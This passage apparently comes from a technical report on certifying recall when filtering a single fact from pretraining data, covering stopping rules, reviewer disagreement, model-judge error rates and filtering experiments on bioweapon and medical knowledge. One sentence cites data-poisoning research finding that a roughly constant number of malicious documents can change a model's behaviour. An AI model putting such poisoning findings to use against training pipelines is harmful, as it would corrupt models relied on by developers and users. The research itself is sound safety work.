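The knee rule, which has no adjustable recall goal, averaged 90% recall, but recall ranged from 36% to 100% in the middle 80% of its runs. Repke and colleagues found that the number of relevant documents found often levels off, then rises again when the classifier finds a new cluster. Many rules stop the search during the plateau. In the search for Varn, the first page about "the chemist who discovered ostrine" could lead the classifier to a cluster of similar pages, but a search that had already stopped would miss them.

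The reliable rules required a lot of extra reading. With a 95% goal, the hypergeometric rule required reading an average of 34% of the documents that remained when recall reached the goal. The figure was 48% for QuantCI and 52% for the quantile rule, not counting the work of finding the hidden documents.

Quant had done much better in Yang and colleagues' tests, partly because those tests measured how far recall was from the goal in either direction, while Repke and colleagues counted how often it fell short. One of the researchers behind the newer comparison helped invent the hypergeometric rule, which performed best in it, although the code and simulation data are public. The comparison also excluded most collections in which fewer than 1% of documents were relevant, so its results don't show how QuantCI would perform when only one document in a million is relevant. The quantile rule's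 guarantees don't depend on such tests.

Rules of thumb are still useful for deciding when to pause and run a proper test. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, for example, use their version without random reading to decide when to begin reading at random. If reviewers pause too early, they waste some labels on a test that fails, but they don't report a recall they haven't reached.

### Stopping when more reading wouldn't change the decision

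Two papers from 2026 question whether recall should be the goal. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, consider a patent examiner deciding whether an invention is new. One earlier document that describes the invention is enough to reject the application, and finding 50 more wouldn't change the decision.

Their rule compares the cost of reading the next document with its expected benefit. The examiner continues only if

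ρ · V > c,

where ρ is the probability that the next document provides useful evidence, V is the expected benefit of learning the truth before deciding, and c is the cost of reading one document. In one of their settings, an examiner who starts with even odds has V = 0.25 and c = 0.001, so the next document is worth reading only if it has more than a 0.4% chance of settling the question. Once the examiner finds an earlier description of the invention, V falls to zero. If the most promising documents contain nothing, the examiner becomes more confident that the invention is new, and V falls gradually.

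Fletcher and Stevenson tested this on 1,000 patent applications, half of them for inventions that earlier documents already described. In the setting that required the strongest evidence, the basic version of the rule stopped the search after 3.4 documents on average, with 8% of the relevant ones found, and led to the right decision 89% of the time. The quantile rule led to the right decision every time but required reading 2,148 documents. They conclude that the extra reading wasn't worthwhile, which follows from the values they chose, under which reading 250 documents cancelled out the benefit of an average correct decision.

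*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical reviews that ask whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough to use. One rule stops when the 95% confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely above or below the required level. Another stops when every estimate so far has been on the same side of that level, by a margin that shrinks as more studies come in. Across 135 questions, the rules led to the same conclusion as the full evidence 81% to 97% of the time, with only 18% to 42% of the relevant studies found. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that early estimates can be unstable when there are few studies. Checking the interval after every study also gives reviewers repeated chances to stop on a lucky result.

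These rules would suit someone who only wants to know whether a corpus contains the target fact, because finding one supporting document is enough. To remove the fact, a search has to find every supporting document, since the model can learn the fact from any that remain.

Searchers could still weigh costs against benefits, but they would have to value the search as a whole. Suppose that leaving Varn's birthplace in the corpus would do $1 million of harm. Suppose also that the search has missed 100 supporting documents, any one of which is enough to teach the model the fact. Reading the entire unflagged pool would then be worth $1 million, or a tenth of a cent for each of its billion documents. Reading half of it would be worth almost nothing, because about 50 supporting documents would remain. Searchers who valued each document separately could stop halfway, having spent half the money for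 almost no benefit. A partial search would be worth more if the model needed many documents to learn the fact, so the right stopping point depends on how many it needs.

### Stopping a search of a billion documents

The quantile rule needs randomly sampled supporting documents. When only one document in a million supports the fact, finding 14 of them takes about 14 million labels on average, or 140 years of full-time work for one person. Using 30 or 50 hidden documents would take 30 million or 50 million labels.

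The hypergeometric rule requires about the same number of labels. The search for Varn's birthplace found 900 supporting documents, so certifying 80% recall means ruling out 226 or more misses. To do that, the judge would have to read about 13 million random documents from the unflagged pool without finding any support. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves a lower bound that also applies here, so no stopping rule can give this guarantee from a few thousand labels without further assumptions.

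Larger samples probably wouldn't be worth the extra labeling either. Varn's birthplace is a similar but more extreme case than the articles about Algeria. Finding each additional hidden document takes a million labels, while the judge can read the entire flagged set with 10,000.

If the searchers did use 14 hidden documents, they would be unlikely to stop too early under this rule. Suppose again that the search has found only pages that name Varn, and that its recall is 30%. The chance that it has already reached all 14 hidden documents is then 0.3^14, or about 1 in 21 million, so the searchers would almost certainly have to continue. But if the classifier can't recognize pages that don't name her, they might have to read most of the corpus to reach the last hidden document.

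The known documents from a historian's list could replace the random ones with almost no effort, but the guarantee would then depend on the list being representative.

The quantile rule becomes practical if the searchers limit their claim to the 200,000 documents that contain the name "Varn". One in 200 of these supports the fact, so collecting 14 hidden documents takes about 2,800 labels, which one person could finish in less than two weeks. A larger sample also makes sense, because each additional hidden document takes only about 200 labels. Going from 14 to 30 adds about 3,200 labels and lets the search stop with two hidden documents unfound. If the classifier ranked those two near the bottom, stopping early could save the judge from reading most of the 200,000 documents. For 90% recall, the minimum is 29 hidden documents, or about 5,800 labels.

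## What happens when relevance judgements are wrong

The sampling tests and stopping rules described so far assume that the judge labels every document correctly. But a judge sometimes accepts a document that doesn't support the fact (a false alarm) and sometimes rejects one that does (an oversight). Some documents have no agreed label, because careful reviewers apply the same definition differently.

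### How far expert reviewers disagree

The law firm Redgrave's June 2026 study, the one with the misleading elusion test, mainly compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In the first, active-learning software from Relativity ranked the documents, and 24 contract lawyers labeled them. In the second, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool, which labeled every document. An expert labeled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and judged 73 relevant.

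The definition of relevance required judgment. Keeling, one of the study's authors, says in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence of complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding federal requirements, so one that only discussed opioid sales didn't count.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, later reanalyzed the data. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert had rejected 61% of those that the lawyers accepted. In the sample of 1,000, those percentages correspond to these counts:

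| | Expert accepted | Expert rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers accepted** | 48 | 76 | 124 |
| **Lawyers rejected** | 25 | 851 | 876 |
| **Total** | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents both judges accept divided by the number at least one accepts. Here it is 48/149, or 0.322.

Overlap is more informative than the overall agreement rate because it leaves out the documents that both judges reject. The lawyers and the expert gave the same label to 899 of the 1,000 documents, a much higher rate than their overlap, but both had rejected 851 of those. In a pretraining corpus, two judges could accept entirely different pages about Ilse Varn and still agree on more than 99.999% of documents.

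An overlap of 0.322 isn't unusual. In the earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When one state archivist labeled the same records twice, the overlap between the two sets of labels was 0.602 to 0.806, depending on the category. Two teams that each accepted 70% of the other's documents would have an overlap of 0.54.

Disagreement on this scale limits measurable recall. If the contract lawyers make the final relevance decisions, recall measured against this expert's labels can't exceed 48/73, or 66%, even if the lawyers review every document.

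Judges should agree more often about a single, definite fact. In *What Should We Remove?*, two reviewers compared math problems from training data with test questions and gave each pair one of six labels. They agreed on 89.4% of 594 pairs, and on 95.9% of the pairs they labeled in a second sample. Few people would disagree that "Ilse Varn was born in Lorvik" states her birthplace, but they might disagree about "The Varns moved to Lorvik in March, and Ilse arrived in May", where "arrived" could mean that she was born or that she traveled there.

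### Why 64% and 88% are not comparable

Redgrave reported 88% recall for aiR and 64% for the active-learning review. Cormack and Grossman object that these figures measure different tasks. The active-learning review found a document only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer then accepted it. For aiR, the software's decision was enough. They calculated recall for both tools under both rules:

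| Final decision | Active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 64% | 59.5% |
| Software alone | 97.2% | 88% |

With the same rule for both, aiR no longer has the higher recall. But the active-learning software reached 97.2% recall by selecting 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. Only about 9% of those would have been relevant, compared with the 29% precision reported for aiR. Cormack and Grossman agree that using the active-learning software this way would probably cost too much. They favor their own method, S-CAL, which roughly matched aiR after training on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels.

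Redgrave says in its defense that it compared whole workflows. In a passage quoted by ACEDS, the study attributes the 64% to the reviewers, quality control and calibration together, rather than the algorithm alone. A client choosing between the two services would want to know about the reviewers' mistakes. Keeling adds that the aiR workflow took about 18 hours of attorney time, while the other took 1,123. These are good reasons to prefer the aiR workflow in this case, but they don't show that aiR recognizes relevant documents better than older software.

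The study covers one collection and one expert. Keeling's article appears on Relativity's website. The sample has only 73 relevant documents, so the gap between 64% and 59.5% is about three documents.

The expert also changed some labels after the blind review. They looked again at 151 documents that aiR had marked relevant and they had marked irrelevant, this time with aiR's reasons and citations, and changed ten to relevant. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that the blind review had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Nobody rechecked the documents that the expert had marked relevant. There was no second expert, so we can't tell whether the first was right to change the ten labels or was merely persuaded by aiR's reasons. Since aiR had already marked all ten documents relevant, adding them could only raise its measured recall.

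### How accurate model judges are

Certifying 90% recall for Varn's birthplace takes 29 million labels, which is affordable only if a language model labels most of the documents. Documents in the Olmo 3 mix average about 1,500 tokens, so 29 million of them contain roughly 44 billion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, processing them all would cost about $4,400.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on a similar task. Both decided whether a passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence that cited it. They chose the same label for 56% of the 6,742 pairs. GPT-4o found support more often than the humans did, labelling 18% of the pairs as "no support", compared with 35% for the humans.

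The human labels weren't necessarily better. Another person relabeled a sample of the pairs where GPT-4o and the first human had disagreed. On the pairs the first human had labeled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first human 31% of the time. Some human judges had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, although the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. GPT-4o sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme, and sometimes ignored the end of the sentence it was checking.

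Thakur and colleagues also had human judges label other pairs after seeing GPT-4o's answer, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, which may explain some of the rise, but the result is still a reason to hide a model's labels from the people checking them. A second model may not be an independent check either, since Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human judges on the disputed pairs.

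GPT-4o is now an old model, and more recent measurements are better, though they come from different tasks. Researchers usually report *sensitivity*, the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and *specificity*, the share of non-matches that it rejects.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognize similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 others, for a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), aiR had 89% recall and 85% precision when compared with human reviewers. In the Redgrave study, its recall was almost the same, but its precision was only 29%. Precision depends heavily on how common relevant documents are and how strictly the judge defines them, so precision on one collection is a poor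 predictor of precision on another.

In *What Should We Remove?*, a cleaning rule that relied partly on a model judge reached 98.2% recall and 98.1% precision on held-out data. Exact matching found only 7% of the same matches. These recall figures cover only candidate pairs from an earlier search, so they don't count any matches that search missed.

### False alarms and oversights in 29 million labels

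Suppose a model labels 29 million unflagged documents and wrongly accepts one in 10,000. A person could recheck those roughly 2,900 documents in about 58 hours. At GPT-5.4's specificity of 96.8%, there would be more than 900,000 false alarms, which would take about nine years to recheck. Most random web pages should be easier to reject than a comment about the same scientific paper, so the false-alarm rate would probably be much lower. The auditor can measure it by running the model on random pages and reading the ones it accepts.

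Relevant documents that the model missed are harder to correct because they are scattered among the roughly 29 million documents it rejected. To find them, people would have to read those documents themselves, which is the work the model was supposed to replace.

If we know the judge's sensitivity, we can adjust the certificate for supporting documents the judge fails to recognize. The audit detects a missed document only if the sample includes it and the judge recognizes it. If the judge recognizes 80% of supporting documents, 125 missed documents are about as likely to show up in the audit as 100 would be with a perfect judge. The limit on misses therefore rises from 100 to 100/0.8, or 125.

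| Judge's sensitivity | Limit on misses with 29 million labels | Certified recall | Labels needed to limit misses to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 90% | 29 million |
| 80% | 125 | 88% | 37 million |
| 50% | 200 | 82% | 58 million |
| 20% | 500 | 64% | 146 million |

These figures assume that people have confirmed the 900 supporting documents the search found, and that rechecking shows every document the model marked as supporting in the sample to be a false positive.

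The same oversights do more damage in the flagged set. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity had also judged the 10,000 flagged documents and accepted 900. The flagged set would then contain 1,125 supporting documents, and 225 of them would stay in the corpus. The search would still have at least 90% recall, since it flagged 1,125 of at most 1,250 supporting documents. But the developers would delete only 900 of the 1,250, or 72%. They can avoid most of this loss by having people read the flagged set, which takes about 200 hours.

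### The noisy-label certificate

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* gives a formal version of this adjustment. It assumes that the judge accepts each supporting document with probability at least s_min, and that its errors on different documents are independent. Let η be the true elusion, and let U be the Clopper–Pearson upper limit calculated from the judge's labels. The argument has three steps:

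1. The judge would accept at least s_min · η of the unflagged pool, because it recognizes at least that share and false alarms can only add to it.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share that the judge would accept is no more than U.
3. Therefore s_min · η ≤ U, which gives η ≤ U / s_min.

False alarms make this limit higher than necessary, but never invalid.

The minimum s_min has to hold for every supporting document. A model that always gives the same answer to the same page has either a 0 or 1 probability of accepting it, so if the model rejects even one supporting page, s_min is zero and the limit is useless. The three steps still work if we instead divide U by the judge's average sensitivity over the missed documents. But measuring that average directly would require a random sample of the missed documents, which nobody has.

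False alarms in the flagged set can make certified recall too high, so Anthony and Nobari require either a known minimum specificity or labels that someone has rechecked.

### The standard correction for known error rates

A certificate limits how many documents the search could have missed. To estimate the actual number, researchers often use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it as follows. Let θ be the true share of relevant documents, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The share p that the judge accepts consists of relevant documents it recognizes and irrelevant ones it wrongly accepts:

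p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If a judge with GPT-5.4's error rates from the test on review comments accepts 10% of documents, the estimated share of relevant documents is 8.1%. If it accepted only 3%, the estimate would be negative, because false alarms alone should account for 3.2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this correction with a confidence interval, and estimates q₀ and q₁ from documents that people have also labeled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, which happens when the judge does little better than chance.

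The correction works badly for Varn's birthplace even with a good judge. If the search missed 100 documents, a sample of 29 million would contain about three of them, among 2,900 false alarms. That second number would typically vary by about 54 from sample to sample. The correction would also need an almost exact false-alarm rate. A 1% error in that rate would change the count by 29 documents and the estimated number of misses by about 1,250, assuming 80% sensitivity.

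Rechecking the hits solves this problem by removing the false alarms, and the formula then reduces to θ = p / q₁. But if no hits survive, p and the estimate are both zero, whether the judge recognizes 90% of supporting documents or 1%. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a similar result from a test of a food-ordering assistant. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people found 23 defects in them, and no correction could recover those defects from a rate of zero. Most of the fault lay in how the developers had connected the check, since the model judge had often detected such defects.

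U is above zero even when there are no hits, so dividing it by the sensitivity still gives a useful upper limit, provided the sensitivity is accurate for the documents that the search missed.

### Plain statements and indirect mentions

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same wherever we use the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges this assumption when it extends rates from 164 labeled pairs to 65,704 others. In a search for documents that support a fact, the assumption is probably false, because people mostly test the judge on documents they could find.

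Implied support is harder for a model to recognize. Deciding whether one text entails another is a task called *natural language inference* (NLI). Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, found that leading NLI models struggle when a text only implies a statement. Training language models on examples of implied entailment helped, and the improvement carried over to other datasets.

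*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports entailment scores of 0.92 for factual statements and 0.40 for deducible ones on one dataset, and 0.76 and 0.35 on another. NLI models also gave high scores to some meaningless sentences that shared words with the text, and treated accusations as established facts. A judge that scores pages this way might accept a page on which a rival merely claims that Varn was born in Lorvik, and reject the post office story.

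Suppose a judge recognizes 98% of plain statements and 20% of indirect mentions. The auditor tests it on known supporting documents, 95% of which are plain statements, and measures a sensitivity of 94%. But the search has found most of the plain statements, so 90% of the documents it missed are indirect mentions. The judge's sensitivity on those documents is only 28%.

| Sensitivity used | Limit on misses | Certified recall |
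|---|---|---|
| 94%, from the known documents | 106 | 89% |
| 28%, for the missed documents | 360 | 71% |

The auditor can't calculate the second row without knowing what the missed documents are like. It is safer to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of support, using rewritten pages like those in the stress tests, and take the lowest result. For example, if the judge recognizes 80 of 100 rewritten pages that never name Varn, its sensitivity for that kind of page is at least 72% with 95% confidence. The limit on misses then rises from 100 to 139. Because the sensitivity and the audit each carry a 5% risk of error, the combined certificate has only 90% confidence, and it covers only the kinds of page the auditor tested.

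Better instructions can raise the judge's sensitivity. A judge given a list of Varn's aliases and discoveries should accept the ostrine page even if it doesn't know who discovered ostrine. The instructions also need to allow the judge to use the rest of the page, which the instructions in the LMEnt test didn't do.

The auditor should avoid using the same model for the search and the audit. If the search classifier learned from a model that doesn't recognize the ostrine page as relevant, and that model also labels the audit sample, the audit will probably fail to show that the search missed the page.

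Oversights also affect the stopping rules that depend on hidden documents. Suppose a model labels random pages until it finds 14 that support the fact, and people confirm all 14. If the model recognizes only pages that name Varn, all 14 will name her. A search that finds only such pages can then find all 14 hidden documents and stop, although two-thirds of the supporting documents may never name her.

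## How many missed documents are enough to teach the fact

A search certified at 90% recall for Ilse Varn's birthplace could still have missed up to 100 documents. Those documents would stay in the corpus, and the next model would train on them. Whether the model learned the fact would depend on three things recall doesn't measure: how many documents were missed, how clearly they stated the fact and how readily the model learned from them.

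### Recall and the number left behind

If 100,000 documents support a fact, a search with 99% recall misses 1,000 of them. If only 20 support it, a search with 90% recall misses two. The search with the higher recall leaves 500 times as many documents for the model to learn from.

Nobody knows how many documents a model needs to learn a given fact. The table supposes that up to five would be harmless.

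| Supporting documents in the corpus | Left at 90% recall | Left at 99% recall | Recall needed to leave at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | fewer than 1 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% |

Documents about well-known facts are easy to find, but removing these facts requires extremely high recall. A certificate is therefore more useful for removal if it gives the maximum number of missed documents as well as the recall. For Varn's birthplace, using random sampling to certify that at most five documents were missed would take about 393 million labels.

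### How often a model has to see a fact

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in a set and found that models answered a question more accurately when it had more relevant documents. Gottesman and colleagues could count more precisely because their entity labels also cover aliases and pronouns. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the labeled Wikipedia chunks and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions that each link a subject to an answer.

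The number of chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of accuracy, better than the number of mentions of either one or the number of views of their Wikipedia pages. The models reached 66% accuracy when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% over the whole test, which is mostly questions about rare facts.

The models did learn some rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and grouped facts by how many chunks had mentioned both the subject and the answer since the previous test. They report that the model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 such chunks and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000.

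We can't infer from the 8% how likely a model is to learn a fact from ten documents in total. The count covers only one stretch of training, so the model may have seen the same fact earlier. A chunk can also mention both names without stating how they are connected. A fact counted as learned after one correct answer, so some of the 8% may be lucky guesses, especially for questions about someone's country or religion. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that ten leftover documents are harmless.

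Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 chunks but hardly any better on rarer ones. The largest model in the comparison was tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence that a few leftover documents pose little risk with a large model. OLMo-2-1B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored higher, at 13.9% on the whole test, mostly because it got more rare facts right. Its training data probably contained more documents about those facts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning more efficiently.

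*Beyond Data Filtering* cites related evidence from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious documents to the training data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behavior stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same is true of learning facts, 100 leftover pages about Varn are as much of a problem among 10 billion documents as among one billion.

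The wording of the missed documents may matter too. Gottesman and colleagues checked how often the training text named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or an alias. For facts with more than 10 chunks, explicit naming was slightly more common among those the model answered correctly, and the difference was largest above 1,000 chunks. If explicit naming helps models learn, they may also learn the least from the documents a search is most likely to miss. But this is only a correlation, and it didn't appear among facts with 1 to 10 chunks, where the text always named both. We therefore can't tell from this study what a model learns from a few pages about "the chemist who discovered ostrine".

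### Redundancy in lawsuits and in training data

Lawyers have also debated how much missed documents matter. Herbert Roitblat, who studies search in electronic discovery, argues that once recall is reasonably high, the missed documents probably contain nothing important that isn't in the found ones. Buchanan, Forrest and Webber dispute this in a reply.

The case for Roitblat's view is that important information tends to appear in several documents. Suppose k documents contain the same information and a search finds each one independently with probability r. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^k, which rises with k. Removing the information requires finding all k, and the chance of that is r^k, which falls with k. The table shows both probabilities for a search with 80% recall.

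| Documents with the same information | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 1.2% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 1 in 5 billion |

Even for a litigant, the calculation is reliable only if its assumption of independence holds. If every document on a topic uses words that the search doesn't cover, like "unfortunate situation" in the STAIRS lawsuit, the search misses the whole topic. A missed document can also cover a known topic but add a crucial detail, such as the date a manager learned of a defect.

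For removal, the 100 missed pages about Varn matter even though they only repeat what the other 900 say, because each page gives the model another chance to learn her birthplace. A court might reasonably excuse missing them because they add no new information.

### Filtering out whole subjects

The main filtering experiments remove broad subjects, such as medicine or the biology behind bioweapons, rather than single facts. They show what happens when developers train a model on a corpus filtered with an imperfect search.

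O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from learning biology related to bioweapons, and measured this knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the subject. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the 410 million web documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final stage. They also tested a two-step filter, which sent those documents to a classifier and removed only the ones classified as relevant.

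| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Biology, all options shown | Biology, each answer scored separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models came close to the 25% that random guessing would score on the biology questions. Their general performance either barely changed or improved. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same experiments, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

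O'Brien and colleagues report that their list of terms had 98% recall, but their test couldn't measure how many relevant web pages the list missed, because the only relevant web pages in the test were ones the list had already flagged. The other relevant documents were scientific papers and rewritten versions of those papers. The experiment shows that the filter worked well, but not how much recall it needed to do so.

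A filter can also do well on test documents and then work less well than expected in training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. The best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1. It took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used a smaller one that scored 0.94.

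Filtering lowered the new model's accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained. Adding the classifier with the best F1 score as a second step made the model slightly better at these questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differed from the artificial ones in the test. They checked some flagged documents by hand, but this couldn't reveal what the filter had missed. The remaining knowledge may come from missed documents or from ordinary science that the filter correctly kept.

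### Giving up precision to gain recall

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and chose to remove many non-medical documents so that they would miss fewer medical ones. They scored every document with a classifier. The cutoff with the best F1 score would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus, so they instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20% of all tokens. This removed 99% of the medical documents with a precision of 0.45, meaning that more than half of the removed documents weren't medical.

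Glarou and Jaggi measured this recall on documents drawn at random from the corpus, which is a much better test than using pages already flagged. But the labels came from a language model, and had an F1 score of 0.89 on 300 documents that the researchers labeled by hand. The filter's 99% recall is therefore its recall on documents that the model labeled medical.

If medical documents are about as long as the others, the figures imply that they make up about 9% of the corpus. In a corpus of a billion documents, even a filter with 99% recall would miss about 900,000 medical documents.

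Giving up precision loses much less data when the target is a single fact. Developers who wanted to remove Varn's birthplace could delete all 200,000 documents that contain the name "Varn", which make up only 0.02% of the corpus. This would remove every supporting document that names her, and no one would have to judge a page. Deleting the 3 million documents that contain "Varn", "Lorvik" or "ostrine" would still remove only 0.3% of the corpus. But the model could then answer almost no questions about Varn, the town or the substance, and the Russian page in Cyrillic would remain.

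A more precise option is to remove only the relevant words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical, then either hid those tokens from the model or stopped it from learning to predict them. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens hidden, using about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Matching a model trained with whole documents removed took about 1/30 of the compute.

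One reason to remove only part of a document is that the relevant passage may be short. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some French from snippets in English web pages. Similarly, someone removing Varn's birthplace could delete one sentence from the 3,000-word history of the Lorvik post office and keep the rest. The classifier would still have to recognize that sentence, and Rathi and Radford trained theirs to recognize a subject with its own vocabulary rather than one particular fact.

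They also tested stricter cutoffs, removing up to half of all tokens. A strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on other subjects, and a large enough model can learn those subjects from what remains. Even a poor classifier can therefore filter effectively, given enough training compute, although stricter filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything.

### What a few leftover documents do

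Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels to test how errors affect filtering. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when errors were rare, but further errors mattered less once they were common. They flipped labels in both directions, so the results combine the effects of missing medical tokens and removing non-medical ones.

*Beyond Data Filtering* tests the effect of missed documents alone, using the English and Spanish children's stories described earlier. The stories contained about 720 million tokens of Spanish, so a filter with 99% recall left about 7 million. A 64-million-parameter model trained on the remaining data predicted Spanish better than one trained on perfectly filtered data. Most of the benefit of filtering disappeared quickly as the share of missed stories rose.

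Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that this trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

We can't use results for a broad subject to predict what would happen with a single fact, because a test on a subject averages over many facts. Suppose a subject consists of 10,000 facts, each supported by ten separate documents, and a filter misses 1% of the documents at random. About 10% of the facts still have at least one supporting document, and fewer than 0.5% have more than one. A model trained on the filtered data would probably do badly on a test of the whole subject. But if 100,000 documents support one fact, a filter with the same recall leaves 1,000 documents that teach it.

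Conversely, a filter with 99% recall on chemistry documents overall could miss every document about Varn's birthplace, and scores on a general chemistry test would hardly change.

### Asking the model

Developers can also test the model, for example by asking it where Varn was born. This test picks up the effect of documents that nobody found, as well as anything the model inferred from scattered evidence that a count of supporting documents may leave out.

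The format of the questions can change the result. In the biology test used by O'Brien and colleagues, choosing the longest answer every time gave 46% accuracy. Three language models that saw only the answer options all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The researchers removed those questions from the multiple-choice test, but the filtered models still scored well above chance when they could see all the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general strategies for multiple-choice tests.

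The filtered models might also have scored worse because filtering had removed practice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the difference remained.

Testing for a single fact is harder. Chen and colleagues could measure accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points because they had many separate questions, but asking where Varn was born in 500 different ways doesn't provide 500 independent tests. Paraphrases, other languages and descriptions that don't name her are still worth trying, since a model may answer one version and not another.

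A better measure is the probability the model gives to "Lorvik" compared with other towns. Testers could ask the same question about chemists from the same region whose birthplaces don't appear in the corpus. If Lorvik also gets a higher probability than other towns for those chemists, the model's answer about Varn may be based only on general information. If this happens only for Varn, the model has probably learned something about her.

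Passing such a test doesn't show that the fact is absent from the corpus or that the next model will pass. Gottesman and colleagues found that models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, so the same model could fail after more training. A list of supporting documents remains useful for every model trained on the corpus, but developers have to repeat the test for each model.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

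A model may have learned a fact but not state it when asked. To look for hidden knowledge, researchers fine-tune the model and measure how much additional text it needs to match an unfiltered model. The table compares filtering with unlearning after training. RMU, an unlearning method, disrupts how the model represents text on the unwanted subject. Circuit breaking similarly disrupts the model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

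| Experiment | What the model had to match | After filtering | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Prediction of biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens (RMU) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Prediction of medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens (filtering and RMU) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Accuracy on biology questions | Still lower after about 300 million tokens | Matched after a small amount of training (circuit breaking) |

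One filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, the length of about 70 average documents in the Olmo 3 mix, while another was still behind after 3,000 times as many. The experiments used different models and subjects, and the choice of measure probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, while answering a question often requires a specific fact. Relearning speeds are therefore useful for comparing methods within an experiment, but no general number of tokens proves that a model has lost the knowledge.

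This kind of test doesn't work if the fine-tuning text states Varn's birthplace, because any model can learn the fact from that text. Testers should use other text, such as other facts about Varn or unrelated articles. If the model then starts answering "Lorvik", it must have kept some information about her birthplace or inferred it from other information it had learned.

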